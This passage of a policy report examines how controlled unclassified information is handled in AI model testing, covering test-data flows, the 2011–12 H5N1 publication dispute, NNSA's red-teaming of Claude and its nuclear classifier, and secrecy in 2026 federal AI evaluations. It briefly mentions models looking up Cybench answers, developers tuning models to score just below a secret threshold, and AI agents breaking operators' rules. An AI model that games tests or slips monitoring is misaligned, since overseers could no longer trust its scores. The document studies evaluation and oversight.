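An open system interacts with its surroundings and may change as a result, as a chatbot does when it learns from its users' messages. A closed system stays the same after deployment unless its developers change it, and ISOO says it often gives the same output for the same input. A one-way system, which ISOO also calls "asymmetric", can take in outside information but does not use or share what the user enters beyond the session or a boundary set by the administrator.

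Many language models do not fit neatly into the first two types. Their internal settings stay fixed between updates, as in a closed system, but they may answer the same question differently each time. A model can also be closed in ISOO's sense while the company that runs it keeps a copy of every prompt. The one-way type comes closest to what a CUI test needs because its definition covers what happens to the user's information. But paragraph 7 mentions none of the types, so calling a system closed or one-way does not by itself make it lawful to use.

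Web search can defeat a one-way design because the model has to send out search queries, which may repeat part of the controlled question. A tester could switch search off or give the model a stored collection of web pages instead, but either change would make the test less realistic.

### The path of one marked question

A federal agency has hired a contractor to test whether a model can help hackers. One test question describes an unpatched flaw in the agency's benefits website and asks how an intruder could use it. The question and its reference answer both carry the banner "CUI//ISVI", where "ISVI" stands for information systems vulnerability information.

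The question is stored in a file on the contractor's server, with copies on the writers' laptops and in the nightly backup, and all of these machines need the protections in the contract. A program called a test harness reads the file, sends the question to the model and records the reply. The contractor would do better to put the CUI banner in the harness's records than in the prompt. With the banner in the prompt, the model might refuse to answer or behave differently, and the label would then affect the score.

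Encryption protects the question on its way to the model provider, but the provider's servers normally must decrypt it before the model can process it. They hold a readable copy in memory and may keep one longer to speed up repeated prompts. If the contract contains the defence clause, the provider's cloud must meet the FedRAMP Moderate standard or its equivalent.

The provider may also log prompts and replies for billing, repairs or the detection of misuse. A misuse filter is designed to flag questions like one about breaking into a government website, and might send the question to an employee for review. The contract should therefore specify who can read the logs and when the provider must delete them, and forbid the provider from training models on the question.

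The harness then sends the reply to an automated grader, usually a second AI model. The grader needs the question, the reply and the reference answer. The tested model never sees the reference answer, so the grading request is often the most sensitive message in the run. If another company runs the grader, its servers and logs need the same protection as the first provider's. The contractor could avoid this by running a smaller grading model on its own secure server, if that model's grades agree with a human expert's.

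Finally, the harness stores a transcript with the question, the reply and often the grader's explanation. Ten attempts produce ten transcripts and ten grading requests, plus any copies in the providers' logs. One reply may describe a second flaw that the agency did not know about. Engineers also tend to paste striking passages into spreadsheets, chat messages and draft reports, where the harness can no longer mark them. When the agency fixes the website and decontrols the question, someone still has to check whether the transcripts contain anything that needs protection.

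### Three places to run the model

| Where the model runs | Who holds the question | Fit with the CUI rules | Main drawback for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial interface | The tester and the model provider | Poor, unless the provider can show that its systems meet the CUI standard | The provider may keep or review prompts |
| Authorised government cloud | The tester and a cloud provider that the government has vetted | Good on the looser reading of paragraph 7, but barred to agency staff on the strict one | The newest models may not be available |
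| Model inside an agency's controlled network | The agency | Good on both readings if the network has no outside connections | The agency needs the model itself and powerful computers to run it |

Testing through the ordinary interface gives the most realistic result because the public uses the same product. It suits harmless questions and, if the tester trusts the provider's privacy terms, dangerous questions that no CUI category covers.

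An authorised cloud is the practical choice for most CUI, but testers still have to check that the authorisation covers every feature they plan to use, including web search and the grader. The government version of a model may also have different safeguards or lag behind the public one, in which case its score is weaker evidence about the product an attacker could buy.

An agency can easily install an open-weight model on its own network. To install a closed commercial model, it would need the developer to hand over the model's weights, the company's most valuable secret, and it would then have to protect those as well as its own questions. In October 2026 the Pentagon's research chief ordered a study of how to bring commercial AI and cloud services onto classified networks, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*. The study will cover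 buildings, computing equipment, security approvals and how vendors access data. A CUI network needs less protection than a classified one, but the agency would face many of the same problems.

The controlled network could also belong to the AI company, which would keep the model on its own systems and secure one part of them to the standard in the contract. Agency staff might then be unable to enter the questions, because paragraph 7, read strictly, bars any system connected to infrastructure outside the agency's control. In that case, the company's engineers would have to run the test.

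### A proposed trial with export-licence data

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that licenses exports of dual-use goods, may have to make this choice for commodity classification, a harmless task in which its staff decide which export-control category an item belongs to. In *Evaluating LLM Capabilities for Commodity Classification*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, has proposed a pilot programme to test whether language models can do this task.

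IAPS first tried a few questions of its own on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which could look up federal regulations. The model identified an Nvidia circuit board from a picture and recognised a controlled chip-making machine from its name, despite a typo in the question. But it sometimes relied on hints in the wording, such as when the figures in a description matched a category's thresholds. IAPS called the results promising and recommended a harder test with real BIS data, including manufacturers' datasheets and letters about how the buyer will use the item. BIS can tolerate few errors, because checking a classification takes a person as long as making one.

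The invented questions contained no CUI, so IAPS could publish them and use a commercial model. Information from real licence applications is CUI, so IAPS suggests that BIS use AI tools it already has and that meet the requirements for CUI. It considers ChatGPT Enterprise suitable because it is available at FedRAMP Moderate.

BIS could follow that advice under the looser reading of paragraph 7. Under the strict reading, its employees could not enter licence data into ChatGPT Enterprise if it ran on servers outside the bureau's control, whatever its FedRAMP status. IAPS does not discuss the notice. BIS would be wise to get a written answer from ISOO on which reading applies before it starts.

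IAPS also wants the eventual benchmark to compare models from several companies and at several levels of ability. If the benchmark used real licence data, each model would need its own approved system. BIS might then compare only the models it was allowed to use and not learn whether a better one was available.

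## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

A contract can protect an AI test because both sides accept the restrictions before anyone writes a question. In December 2011 the US government tried to restrict two unclassified scientific papers already submitted to journals. It asked the journals to leave out key details and planned to share the full papers with selected scientists. By April 2012 it had dropped the plan and supported publication.

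The papers concerned H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely spreads between people but often kills those it infects. By February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin-Madison and Ron Fouchier at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam led separate teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Both teams found genetic changes that let laboratory versions of the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. Nobody had known whether H5N1 could spread this way among mammals. Knowing this would help governments decide how much to prepare for a pandemic, but publishing the detailed methods might also help someone start one.

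### From redaction to publication

NIH did not realise that the results could be misused until the teams submitted their manuscripts. In October 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of outside experts that advises the government, reviewed the manuscripts. The board unanimously advised against publishing them in full, although in 2005 it had supported publishing research on the reconstructed 1918 pandemic virus.

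The board proposed that the journals print the conclusions and explain the public health benefits and safety precautions, but omit the details needed to repeat the experiments. NIH (2012) explained that those details could help people who wished to do harm. The board also worried that more laboratories would take up the work and that one of them might accidentally release a virus, according to Butler and Ledford in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*.

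The government passed the advice to the journals on December 20, a step that CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called unprecedented. The editors agreed to consider the advice only if flu researchers and health officials who needed the missing details could get them. According to NSABB's *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative* (2012), the government then began looking for a secure way to share the details with people who had suitable credentials.

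In January 2012 leading flu researchers began a 60-day pause in this kind of work to allow time for debate, but the pause lasted a year. In February a WHO meeting of flu and public health experts favoured full publication. Critics thought WHO had invited so many flu virologists that the result was predictable.

The authors revised their papers, and the board met again on March 29 and 30. Members spoke to the authors and heard a classified briefing from security officials. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that they voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions after some scientific corrections.

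The majority had concluded that neither paper appeared to describe a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air between ferrets. It also thought the findings could improve flu monitoring in animals and people. The six dissenters believed that Fouchier's virus was probably about as dangerous as the natural one and that his paper could help someone misuse it in the near term. They also doubted that existing monitoring systems could make much use of the findings. All 18 members had read the same papers and heard the same briefing. NSABB later wrote that such decisions depend on "informed but subjective judgments".

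The Department of Health and Human Services, NIH's parent department, accepted the new advice, and both journals published in 2012.

### Why restricted sharing never began

When the board met in March, officials told it they still had not found a way to share the details securely. The department eventually decided that restricted sharing was not feasible for these two papers.

The most basic problem was that nobody had the job of deciding who qualified for access. Philip Campbell, the editor of *Nature*, later set out the practical questions for a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. The committee's report, *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), lists his questions, which were who would hold the data, who would set the criteria for access, who would apply them, and how a university could keep the details confidential once its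 scientists had them. The Congressional Research Service also asked what would happen to a recipient who passed the details on.

The government might have resolved these questions with more time and money. It already vetted scientists who handled certain dangerous pathogens, and the Congressional Research Service suggested that system as a possible model. But officials were trying to design the arrangement while two journals waited for an answer.

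They also could not force anyone to keep the details secret. The board could only advise, and the NIH director, on his lawyers' advice, told its members they had no authority to redact a manuscript. The department had no power over the journals, which had delayed publication voluntarily.

Foreign involvement made the problem harder. Fouchier worked in the Netherlands and had submitted his paper to *Science*, an American journal, while Kawaoka had sent his American research to *Nature*, a British one. Flu research also depends on countries that supply samples of new viruses. Under a 2011 agreement, they do so in return for some of the benefits from the research. Some, including Indonesia, had complained of getting too little. If the United States withheld results, these countries might stop sending samples. The board's majority gave the risk to international cooperation as one reason for publishing,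 but did not say how much weight it gave each reason.

Export control would have complicated any sharing with foreigners. US export rules exempt "fundamental research", but only if scientists ordinarily publish the results and share them widely. A passage removed from a paper could therefore lose the exemption. An American scientist might then need a licence to show it to a foreign colleague, even one in the same laboratory. Harris, a researcher at the University of Maryland, considered this an advantage because licensing would give officials an orderly legal way to decide who should see the passage (Harris 2016).

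The Dutch government did use export control, barring Fouchier from sending his paper to the American journal until he obtained a licence. This let officials stop publication abroad, but it did not create a group of approved readers. Once the paper was licensed and published, anyone could read it. US export rules have a different weakness, which is that they do not apply when Americans exchange information within the United States.

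The Freedom of Information Act was another possible obstacle. If the government had kept the full papers to distribute to approved scientists, someone could have requested them, and the government could not have refused just because they were dangerous. The National Academies noted that agencies need not obtain federally funded data from researchers to answer a request, so leaving the papers with a university or scientific society could have reduced the risk of disclosure. There is little evidence that the Act decided the matter in 2012. NSABB mentioned unresolved legal issues in March but did not name the Act.

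### National Security Decision Directive 189

The government had no middle tier ready partly because its policy on university science did not provide for one. National Security Decision Directive 189, which President Reagan signed in 1985, says that fundamental research should be unrestricted unless the government classifies it. The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share. This definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development. Later administrations reaffirmed the directive, including after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

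Classification would have been a poor fit for the flu papers. The 2009 classification order bars officials from classifying basic science that is not clearly related to national security. Even if these papers had been clearly related to it, the teams had done the work openly, and one team was in another country. In *Options for Management of Potentially Dangerous Information Generated by Life Sciences Research*, Imperiale and Relman (2017), who had both served on the advisory board, consider classification impractical for such work.

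The directive does not stop scientists or journals from withholding details voluntarily. It also allows restrictions "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes", so it does not conflict with a law such as the one behind UCNI. But the National Academies concluded that restricting unclassified fundamental research would require either a specific statute or a change to the directive. By that reasoning, an agency that wanted to create a CUI category for a university's fundamental research by policy, without a statute, would first need the directive to be changed.

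The National Academies had helped shape this choice. A 1982 committee found that most university research should be completely open. It accepted limited restrictions in narrow "gray areas" where a technology was developing quickly, had near-term military uses, could give an adversary a short-term advantage and was not something the adversary already had. The Reagan administration did not adopt controls for those areas.

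In October 2002, after the anthrax attacks, the presidents of the National Academies urged the government not to create vague categories of "sensitive but unclassified" research. They argued that scientists and officials would not know what was restricted, and that the uncertainty would discourage research and weaken security. They objected to unclear criteria more than to controls short of classification, since the 1982 committee had accepted some of those controls.

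CUI partly meets this objection because every category needs a legal authority. Imperiale and Relman still found CUI inadequate for dangerous biology because it was unclear who would authorise and manage the controls. The CUI rule settles this for an agency's own documents, but not for results that only a university holds.

### The case for a tier prepared in advance

The six dissenters and the majority both recommended that the government create a way to give sensitive findings to people with a legitimate need for them. In November 2012, NSABB described controlled access as a middle option between classification and open publication, and noted that it still did not exist.

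The journals' initial response supports this view. They were willing to consider leaving out the details if the right scientists could get them elsewhere, and the editors of *Science* supported an international system for giving those scientists access. With a list of approved readers and a secure place to keep the papers, the government could at least have tried the plan. Imperiale and Relman argue that officials will keep improvising in each new case until they have a system ready.

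Voluntary restriction has also worked on a smaller scale. In 2013 the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on a newly discovered botulinum toxin without its genetic sequence, because available treatments did not appear to work against it. This was easier to arrange than the flu plan because the journal left out one clearly defined item and the authors agreed.

A prepared system might not have changed the result for Kawaoka's paper, since the whole board eventually judged it safe to publish. It would mainly have restricted the details while the board examined the new evidence. It could have mattered more for Fouchier's paper, because members who saw both danger and public health value in the details would have had another choice.

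### The case against restricting open research

The experts at the WHO meeting doubted that redaction would protect much. The teams had not used novel methods, so a knowledgeable scientist could probably work out what was missing. The experts also judged that the practical problems of sharing the details confidentially with groups around the world were "insurmountable". They thought such a system might be useful for other research in future, but only after international agreement on who would run it and who would be liable for leaks.

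Scientists also discuss early results at conferences, exchange emails and post drafts online before a paper is published, so a government that acts when a manuscript reaches a journal may already be too late. If one journal refuses a paper, another may accept it. After the controversy, *Nature* adopted a general policy of not redacting key findings or limiting them to selected readers, partly because other scientists need the methods to check and extend the work.

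Openness can also correct mistaken fears. The National Academies reported that later technical information led some people to think two earlier papers, on mousepox and on botulinum toxin in milk, were less useful for causing harm than they had first seemed. That information might not have emerged if only a few approved readers had seen the papers.

Government policy after 2012 did little to test the alternative. A March 2012 policy told agencies to identify risky life science projects earlier and allowed them to ask researchers to redact results voluntarily. By June 2017, no agency had reported using voluntary redaction as part of a plan for such a project, according to the National Academies. A new charter in April 2012 also ended the board's responsibility for reviewing specific experiments. An agency could make a security review before publication a condition of a grant, which would bind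 even a foreign scientist who accepted the money. But that condition would remove the exemption from export controls for fundamental research, and some universities refuse grants that include it.

The case is weak evidence against a middle tier set up in advance, because nobody had created one. It is stronger evidence that a US label alone cannot contain research whose authors, readers and publishers are in several countries.

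### Biology questions for AI tests

The reference answers are the part of a biology test most like the restricted parts of the flu papers, because they may contain working laboratory methods. A score is more like the papers' conclusions, which the board wanted to publish from the start. An evaluator can publish the score and restrict the answers, but someone still has to hold the answers and decide which outsiders may check them. If a US agency does this, it will face the same questions about foreign reviewers, export licences and information requests. Reviewers may also disagree about which answers are dangerous, as the board did about Fouchier's paper.

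Redaction may fail for similar reasons. A specialist who reads a question about a difficult laboratory step may be able to work out the missing answer from the literature. Withholding the answer would do little to stop the specialist, although it could slow down someone with less training.

The testers' biggest advantage is that they can agree on access rules before they write the questions, while the flu researchers had already finished their experiments. Fewer people also need the test material. Flu researchers and health officials in many countries had a reason to study the new mutations, but a test's readers might be a small group of writers, graders and outside reviewers, who can agree to confidentiality as a condition of the work.

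The reasons for publishing also differ. The flu teams reported new findings that other scientists could build on, while a test question usually asks about something experts already know. Withholding the question therefore hinders science less. It also keeps models from training on the answer, which was not a concern with the flu papers. Academic test writers may still want to publish, because their careers depend on it.

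The 1985 directive would protect only some tests from restriction. It covers federally funded fundamental research, so it could apply to a university team that developed a test under an ordinary research grant and meant to publish it. It would be much less relevant to questions that an agency wrote for its own use, or that a contractor wrote under an agreement to keep them private. It does not cover a company's privately funded test.

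Transcripts are harder to plan for than questions because a model's answers, like the results of an experiment, can be unexpectedly dangerous. Testers can prepare by naming someone to review such answers and agreeing that nobody will circulate them until that person decides who may see them.

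## Federal testing of commercial AI models

In 2012 the government had no system for giving outsiders part of a dangerous document. NNSA later found a way to do this for nuclear weapons information by testing Anthropic's Claude models in a classified setting, then giving the company a list of warning signs that its staff could use. Since June 2026, by contrast, the White House has ordered a classified test of models' hacking ability, kept the unclassified framework around it private and, according to press reports, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of AI models.

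### NNSA's tests of Claude

NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024, according to Axios' *Exclusive: Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Its experts tried to make the model give out dangerous nuclear information, a method known as red teaming. They were to do the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a pilot running until February 2025. The experts worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in one.

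An AI company would struggle to run this test alone. If an Anthropic engineer asked Claude how to make part of a weapon, she might get a confident answer but not know whether it was right, because the correct answer is secret. An NNSA expert would know, but could not tell her the answer or enter it into the company's ordinary cloud. If the model ran inside a classified system, the expert could question it freely.

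Anthropic's August 2025 announcement, *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, describes this work but gives no red-teaming results, so readers cannot tell how much information about weapons any Claude model had.

### The list that NNSA could share

After about a year of red teaming, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of "nuclear risk indicators", signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about weapons development from a harmless one about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. Anthropic wrote that NNSA developed the list "at a classification level such that it could be shared" with the company's team. That probably means the list was unclassified, since few people at an AI company hold clearances, but Anthropic does not say so.

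Anthropic's announcement does not mention CUI or UCNI, and no public document appears to say that either regime covered the list, the example prompts that NNSA supplied, or the test results. UCNI can cover some formerly classified weapons information, but this does not show that NNSA used it here. Anthropic and NNSA may have relied on a private agreement.

Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier, an AI system that sorts conversations much as a spam filter sorts email. To test it, they needed conversations already labelled as harmful or harmless. NNSA had to keep some of its information classified, and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy, so neither could share real examples. Anthropic instead used NNSA's example prompts to generate artificial ones, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran these through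 the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

In preliminary tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labelled 96.2% of all the prompts correctly. The 5.2% of harmful prompts it missed therefore made up 3.8% of the total, which means about 73% of the prompts were harmful. If there were about 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless nuclear conversation in 50 would still have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of those 80. The absence of false alarms is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds, which matters because most people who ask a chatbot about nuclear subjects presumably mean no harm.

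When Anthropic ran the classifier on a portion of Claude's traffic, the classifier raised false alarms on some conversations that were only about events in the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly labelled these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic concluded that the classifier works well outside the laboratory, but its announcement gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for real traffic.

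Anthropic planned to share its approach with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, so that other companies could build similar classifiers with NNSA's help. This is useful to companies but does little for outside scientists, who cannot check whether the indicators catch the right conversations because the announcement includes neither the list of indicators nor the test prompts.

### Whether Claude had secrets to give away

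The AI Now Institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* reports that Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, regards Anthropic's promise as a magic trick and security theatre. Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to stop.

In the announcement that prompted this criticism, Anthropic justified the work by arguing that as models become more capable, developers need to keep checking whether they can provide dangerous technical knowledge. Khlaaf is right that a model cannot repeat a secret it has never seen, but it might work out something dangerous from public facts. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes how John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, showed in 1976 how easily someone could design a nuclear weapon on paper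 from public information alone. A paper design is still a long way from a weapon. Settling the dispute would require published evidence of how much Claude adds to what a determined reader can find in a library, and the red-teaming results that might help are not public.

Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons can be "born secret", meaning classified from the moment it is created. The Princeton article considers whether this could apply to an AI model. If a company can prevent its model from communicating nuclear secrets, perhaps only the outputs would be born secret and not the model itself, though such filtering is far harder with open-weight models. On this reasoning, a company that ran its own test of a model's nuclear weapons knowledge might end up with a classified transcript on an ordinary server before any official had read it.

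### CAISI and the order of June 2026

CAISI has usually worked more openly than NNSA. It tests models before release, and until June 2026 it published information about what they could do and how they compared. Its relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic go back to the Biden administration, when it was called the AI Safety Institute.

In May 2026, while the White House was completing an executive order on AI, CAISI announced that it would also work with Google, Microsoft and xAI. White House officials told CAISI to remove the announcement, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources and republished by Hindustan Times. The report does not say why, or whether the agreements continued.

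President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It gave several departments 60 days to complete two tasks. One was to create a classified process for testing the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and setting the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects classified networks, decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

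The other was a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and can help choose those partners. The public release may be much later. A draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, while some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The signed version added the Commerce Secretary to the list of officials to consult. It does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models.

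The order never mentions CUI. When a company gives the government a model, the order calls for confidentiality, cybersecurity and nondisclosure requirements, which protect the company's property. For information the government gives out, its only provision is that agencies should share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

Suppose NSA finds that a model can break into a particular kind of router through a flaw the manufacturer has not fixed. The developer's engineers need to know enough to make the model refuse such requests, but NSA may not want to name the router. NSA could do what NNSA did and write a less sensitive description, for example of the sequence of requests that should raise an alarm. Somebody would still have to decide how the engineers should store that description and whether they could show it to a colleague in London, because the order does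 not settle either question.

### NSPM-11

A second document from June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), covers AI that the military, the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies use. It gave the Secretary of War, acting through the NSA director, and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing these systems, "at appropriate classification levels". White House officials review the methods before publication "where appropriate". Some methods could therefore become public, but the memorandum includes no criteria for deciding which.

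The memorandum also tells agencies to form partnerships with willing companies, which may include joint red-team exercises and help vetting the companies' staff. Vetting could ease the problem that NNSA faced, because an engineer with a clearance could read the original evidence instead of a reduced version. The memorandum separately calls for a classified annex and for a plan that would include an AI test range for national security uses, if Congress funds it.

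NSPM-11 replaced President Biden's memorandum of October 2024. The summary in AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) says the Biden memorandum prioritized AI safety, security and international cooperation. The Wall Street Journal reported that the new memorandum's section on AI threats mentions security officials but not CAISI.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

In the week after the order, people familiar with the matter told the Wall Street Journal that officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had instructed CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. CAISI continued to test models and work with other agencies. A White House spokeswoman said that the whole administration was "working closely together", but her quoted statement did not address the instruction.

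Some officials were annoyed because they thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. OpenAI defended CAISI in talks with the administration and publicly called for it to have more resources. David Sacks, a White House adviser and venture capitalist, worried that an overzealous testing process could slow the release of new models, whoever ran it.

The instruction was supposed to last while agencies implemented the order. The White House announced in early August that the framework was complete, but three months later CAISI had still not resumed publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Members of Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped.

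### The unpublished framework

A White House official told Axios on August 3 that the framework had been "complete by the deadline", but the White House would not say what was in it (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The framework is unclassified but unpublished, while the benchmarks and thresholds are classified, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

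The next day, White House staff met Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies to discuss the framework. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would get the details. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government would qualify as a trusted partner. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

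CBS News (2026) found on September 10 that the White House had still not released the framework.

Neither Axios nor Forlini mentions a CUI marking on the framework. That absence proves nothing, because the government can leave an unclassified document unpublished without marking it. But a CUI banner would at least identify a category, and therefore a law, that an outsider could read and dispute. As it stands, she does not know whether the companies may discuss the framework, with whom, or for how long.

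The government's dealings with developers were also less voluntary than the framework suggests. According to Forlini, in June the government effectively took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market through export controls, then worked with the company on the models' security before they became available again. The government also worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July.

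### Changes since October

The administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name follows a September 29 order directing agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". On October 4, the president announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

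In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to one of its offices. CAISI had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics feared the White House might alter or mute CAISI's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring CAISI more influence and money. The evidence for interference is thin so far, because the Associated Press did not identify a finding that anyone had changed. If CAISI published its assessments, outsiders could compare them with companies' claims and look for signs of interference.

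CAISI still publishes some of its work. On October 16 it issued guidance with NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on what to do when an AI agent breaks its operator's rules during training or testing. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes ten voluntary practices, such as routing an agent's internet connections through a monitored gateway and being able to shut it down quickly. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the guidance also covers notifying the government and draws on CAISI's experience running secure tests on frontier models. Evidently, CAISI can still publish lessons from its tests when they concern method and do not rank a particular company's model or embarrass the company.

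Six companies also signed a White House accord on September 29, promising internal controls and outside checks. On December 3, the White House announced that the companies would form internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year to monitor model safety, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies would also aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January 2027.

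### Withheld data at NIST

NIST, which houses CAISI, also runs a testing programme that keeps data secret for reasons unrelated to weapons. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reported that NIST launched its AI Technology Evaluation in July 2026 to grade models on data that only NIST provides. ExecutiveGov calls the data "sequestered", which means that NIST keeps it from the people who build the models.

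The aim is to prevent training-data contamination. Nobody would come to harm if the answers leaked, but NIST would have to collect new data.

This is also the only programme described here for which an agency has publicly promised CUI protection. The promise covers what participants submit, so test data that NIST collected itself may not fall under any CUI category.

NIST's approach is less useful for tests that contain dangerous material. NIST can eventually publish a retired set of genomics data so that everyone can check the answers, but it could not publish instructions for a weapon.

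### Secret tests and public findings

A classified test can use material that a public test cannot. NSA could ask a model to exploit a real, unpatched flaw, or to copy a technique the agency has seen a foreign intelligence service use. The results would be better evidence about real attacks than scores on practice puzzles, and developers would find it harder to train on the questions.

The case for a secret threshold is weaker. If companies knew the score at which a model became "covered", one might train its model to score just below it. But a company that wanted to avoid the process could decline to take part, although Anthropic's experience with export controls in June might discourage it from doing so.

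Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher who studies how to test agents, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent that books a flight. A test that checks only whether the booking exists might pass an agent that made a huge mistake while booking it. Someone has to read every step, and in a classified programme only people with clearances can read them. CAISI's parent institute disclosed that models had looked up answers to the public Cybench hacking challenges, so other testers could look for the same fault.

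The Associated Press compares AI testing with the government's car crash tests, whose data officials analyse and share with the public. The comparison works for scores but less well for transcripts, because a transcript of a successful break-in might help someone repeat it, whereas a crash-test report does not help anyone cause a crash.

Public findings also let people outside government judge its decisions. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objected that the framework would not reveal the evaluation criteria, the trusted partners or the reasoning behind any result. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, which usually differs from Cato politically, told the Associated Press that officials should explain such decisions "in the public eye". The government could address both objections without publishing dangerous test questions.

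Mingyan Liu's *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, published by the Federation of American Scientists on October 9, 2026, proposes two changes that would leave the benchmark classified. Liu objects that NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch errors. She wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centers as independent assessors. These centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, do research for the government under long-term agreements. They already have secure buildings and technical staff, and the agreements limit outside work, so they do not depend on money from the AI developers they would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision. Liu accepts that the extra step would take time and money but considers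 both manageable.

She also proposes that NIST, after consulting NSA and CISA, publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. A hospital network or an electricity company currently has no public standard for judging whether it might qualify for early access to a model.

The second proposal is easy to support because the criteria would describe the partners' work and need not reveal anything about the tests. The first would help catch technical errors, but the assessors would be less independent than they seem. NSA is part of the Defense Department, so the department would be choosing who assesses its own agency's work, and those assessors rely on the department for contracts. University critics and foreign institutes would still have no access. A short public summary of how the assessors checked the benchmark and whether they found serious faults would give outsiders some basis for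 judgment without exposing the questions.

### Where the material goes

| Material | Known home |
|---|---|
| Accuracy figures for Anthropic's nuclear classifier | Public |
| The October 2026 guidance on AI incidents | Public |
| Results of NIST's AI Technology Evaluation | Public, by NIST's promise |
| Models and data that participants submit to that programme | CUI |
| Nuclear secrets that NNSA kept back from Anthropic | Classified |
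| The cyber benchmark and its threshold | Classified |
| Test methods under NSPM-11 | "Appropriate" classification levels, with publication possible |
| NNSA's list of nuclear risk indicators | Anthropic has it; no marking stated |
| The August framework | Participating companies only; no marking stated |
| Cyber assessments that agencies share with developers | "As appropriate"; no handling rule stated |
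| CAISI's model assessments since June 2026 | Internal; no rule for release stated |
| CAISI's questions, answers and transcripts on biology and chemistry | No rule stated |

The last row matters most for a middle tier. The June order's classified benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, and NSPM-11 concerns AI that national security agencies use, so neither covers a test of whether a public chatbot could help someone grow a virus. If CAISI wrote such a test, it would have to classify the questions, find a CUI category that fits them, or leave them without a designation. Its engineers would also need to know whether they could put CUI questions to a company's model, because ISOO's notice on AI systems is ambiguous.

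Under the accord, the companies agreed to monitor their models for biological and chemical threats. But a company's own test stays outside CUI, and so does the copy it gives to a private auditor. The Associated Press noted that AI companies can restrict what outside evaluators see and end the arrangement. An auditor who finds a dangerous transcript will have to check the client's contract to learn who else may read it.

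## Restricted test sets run without a government designation

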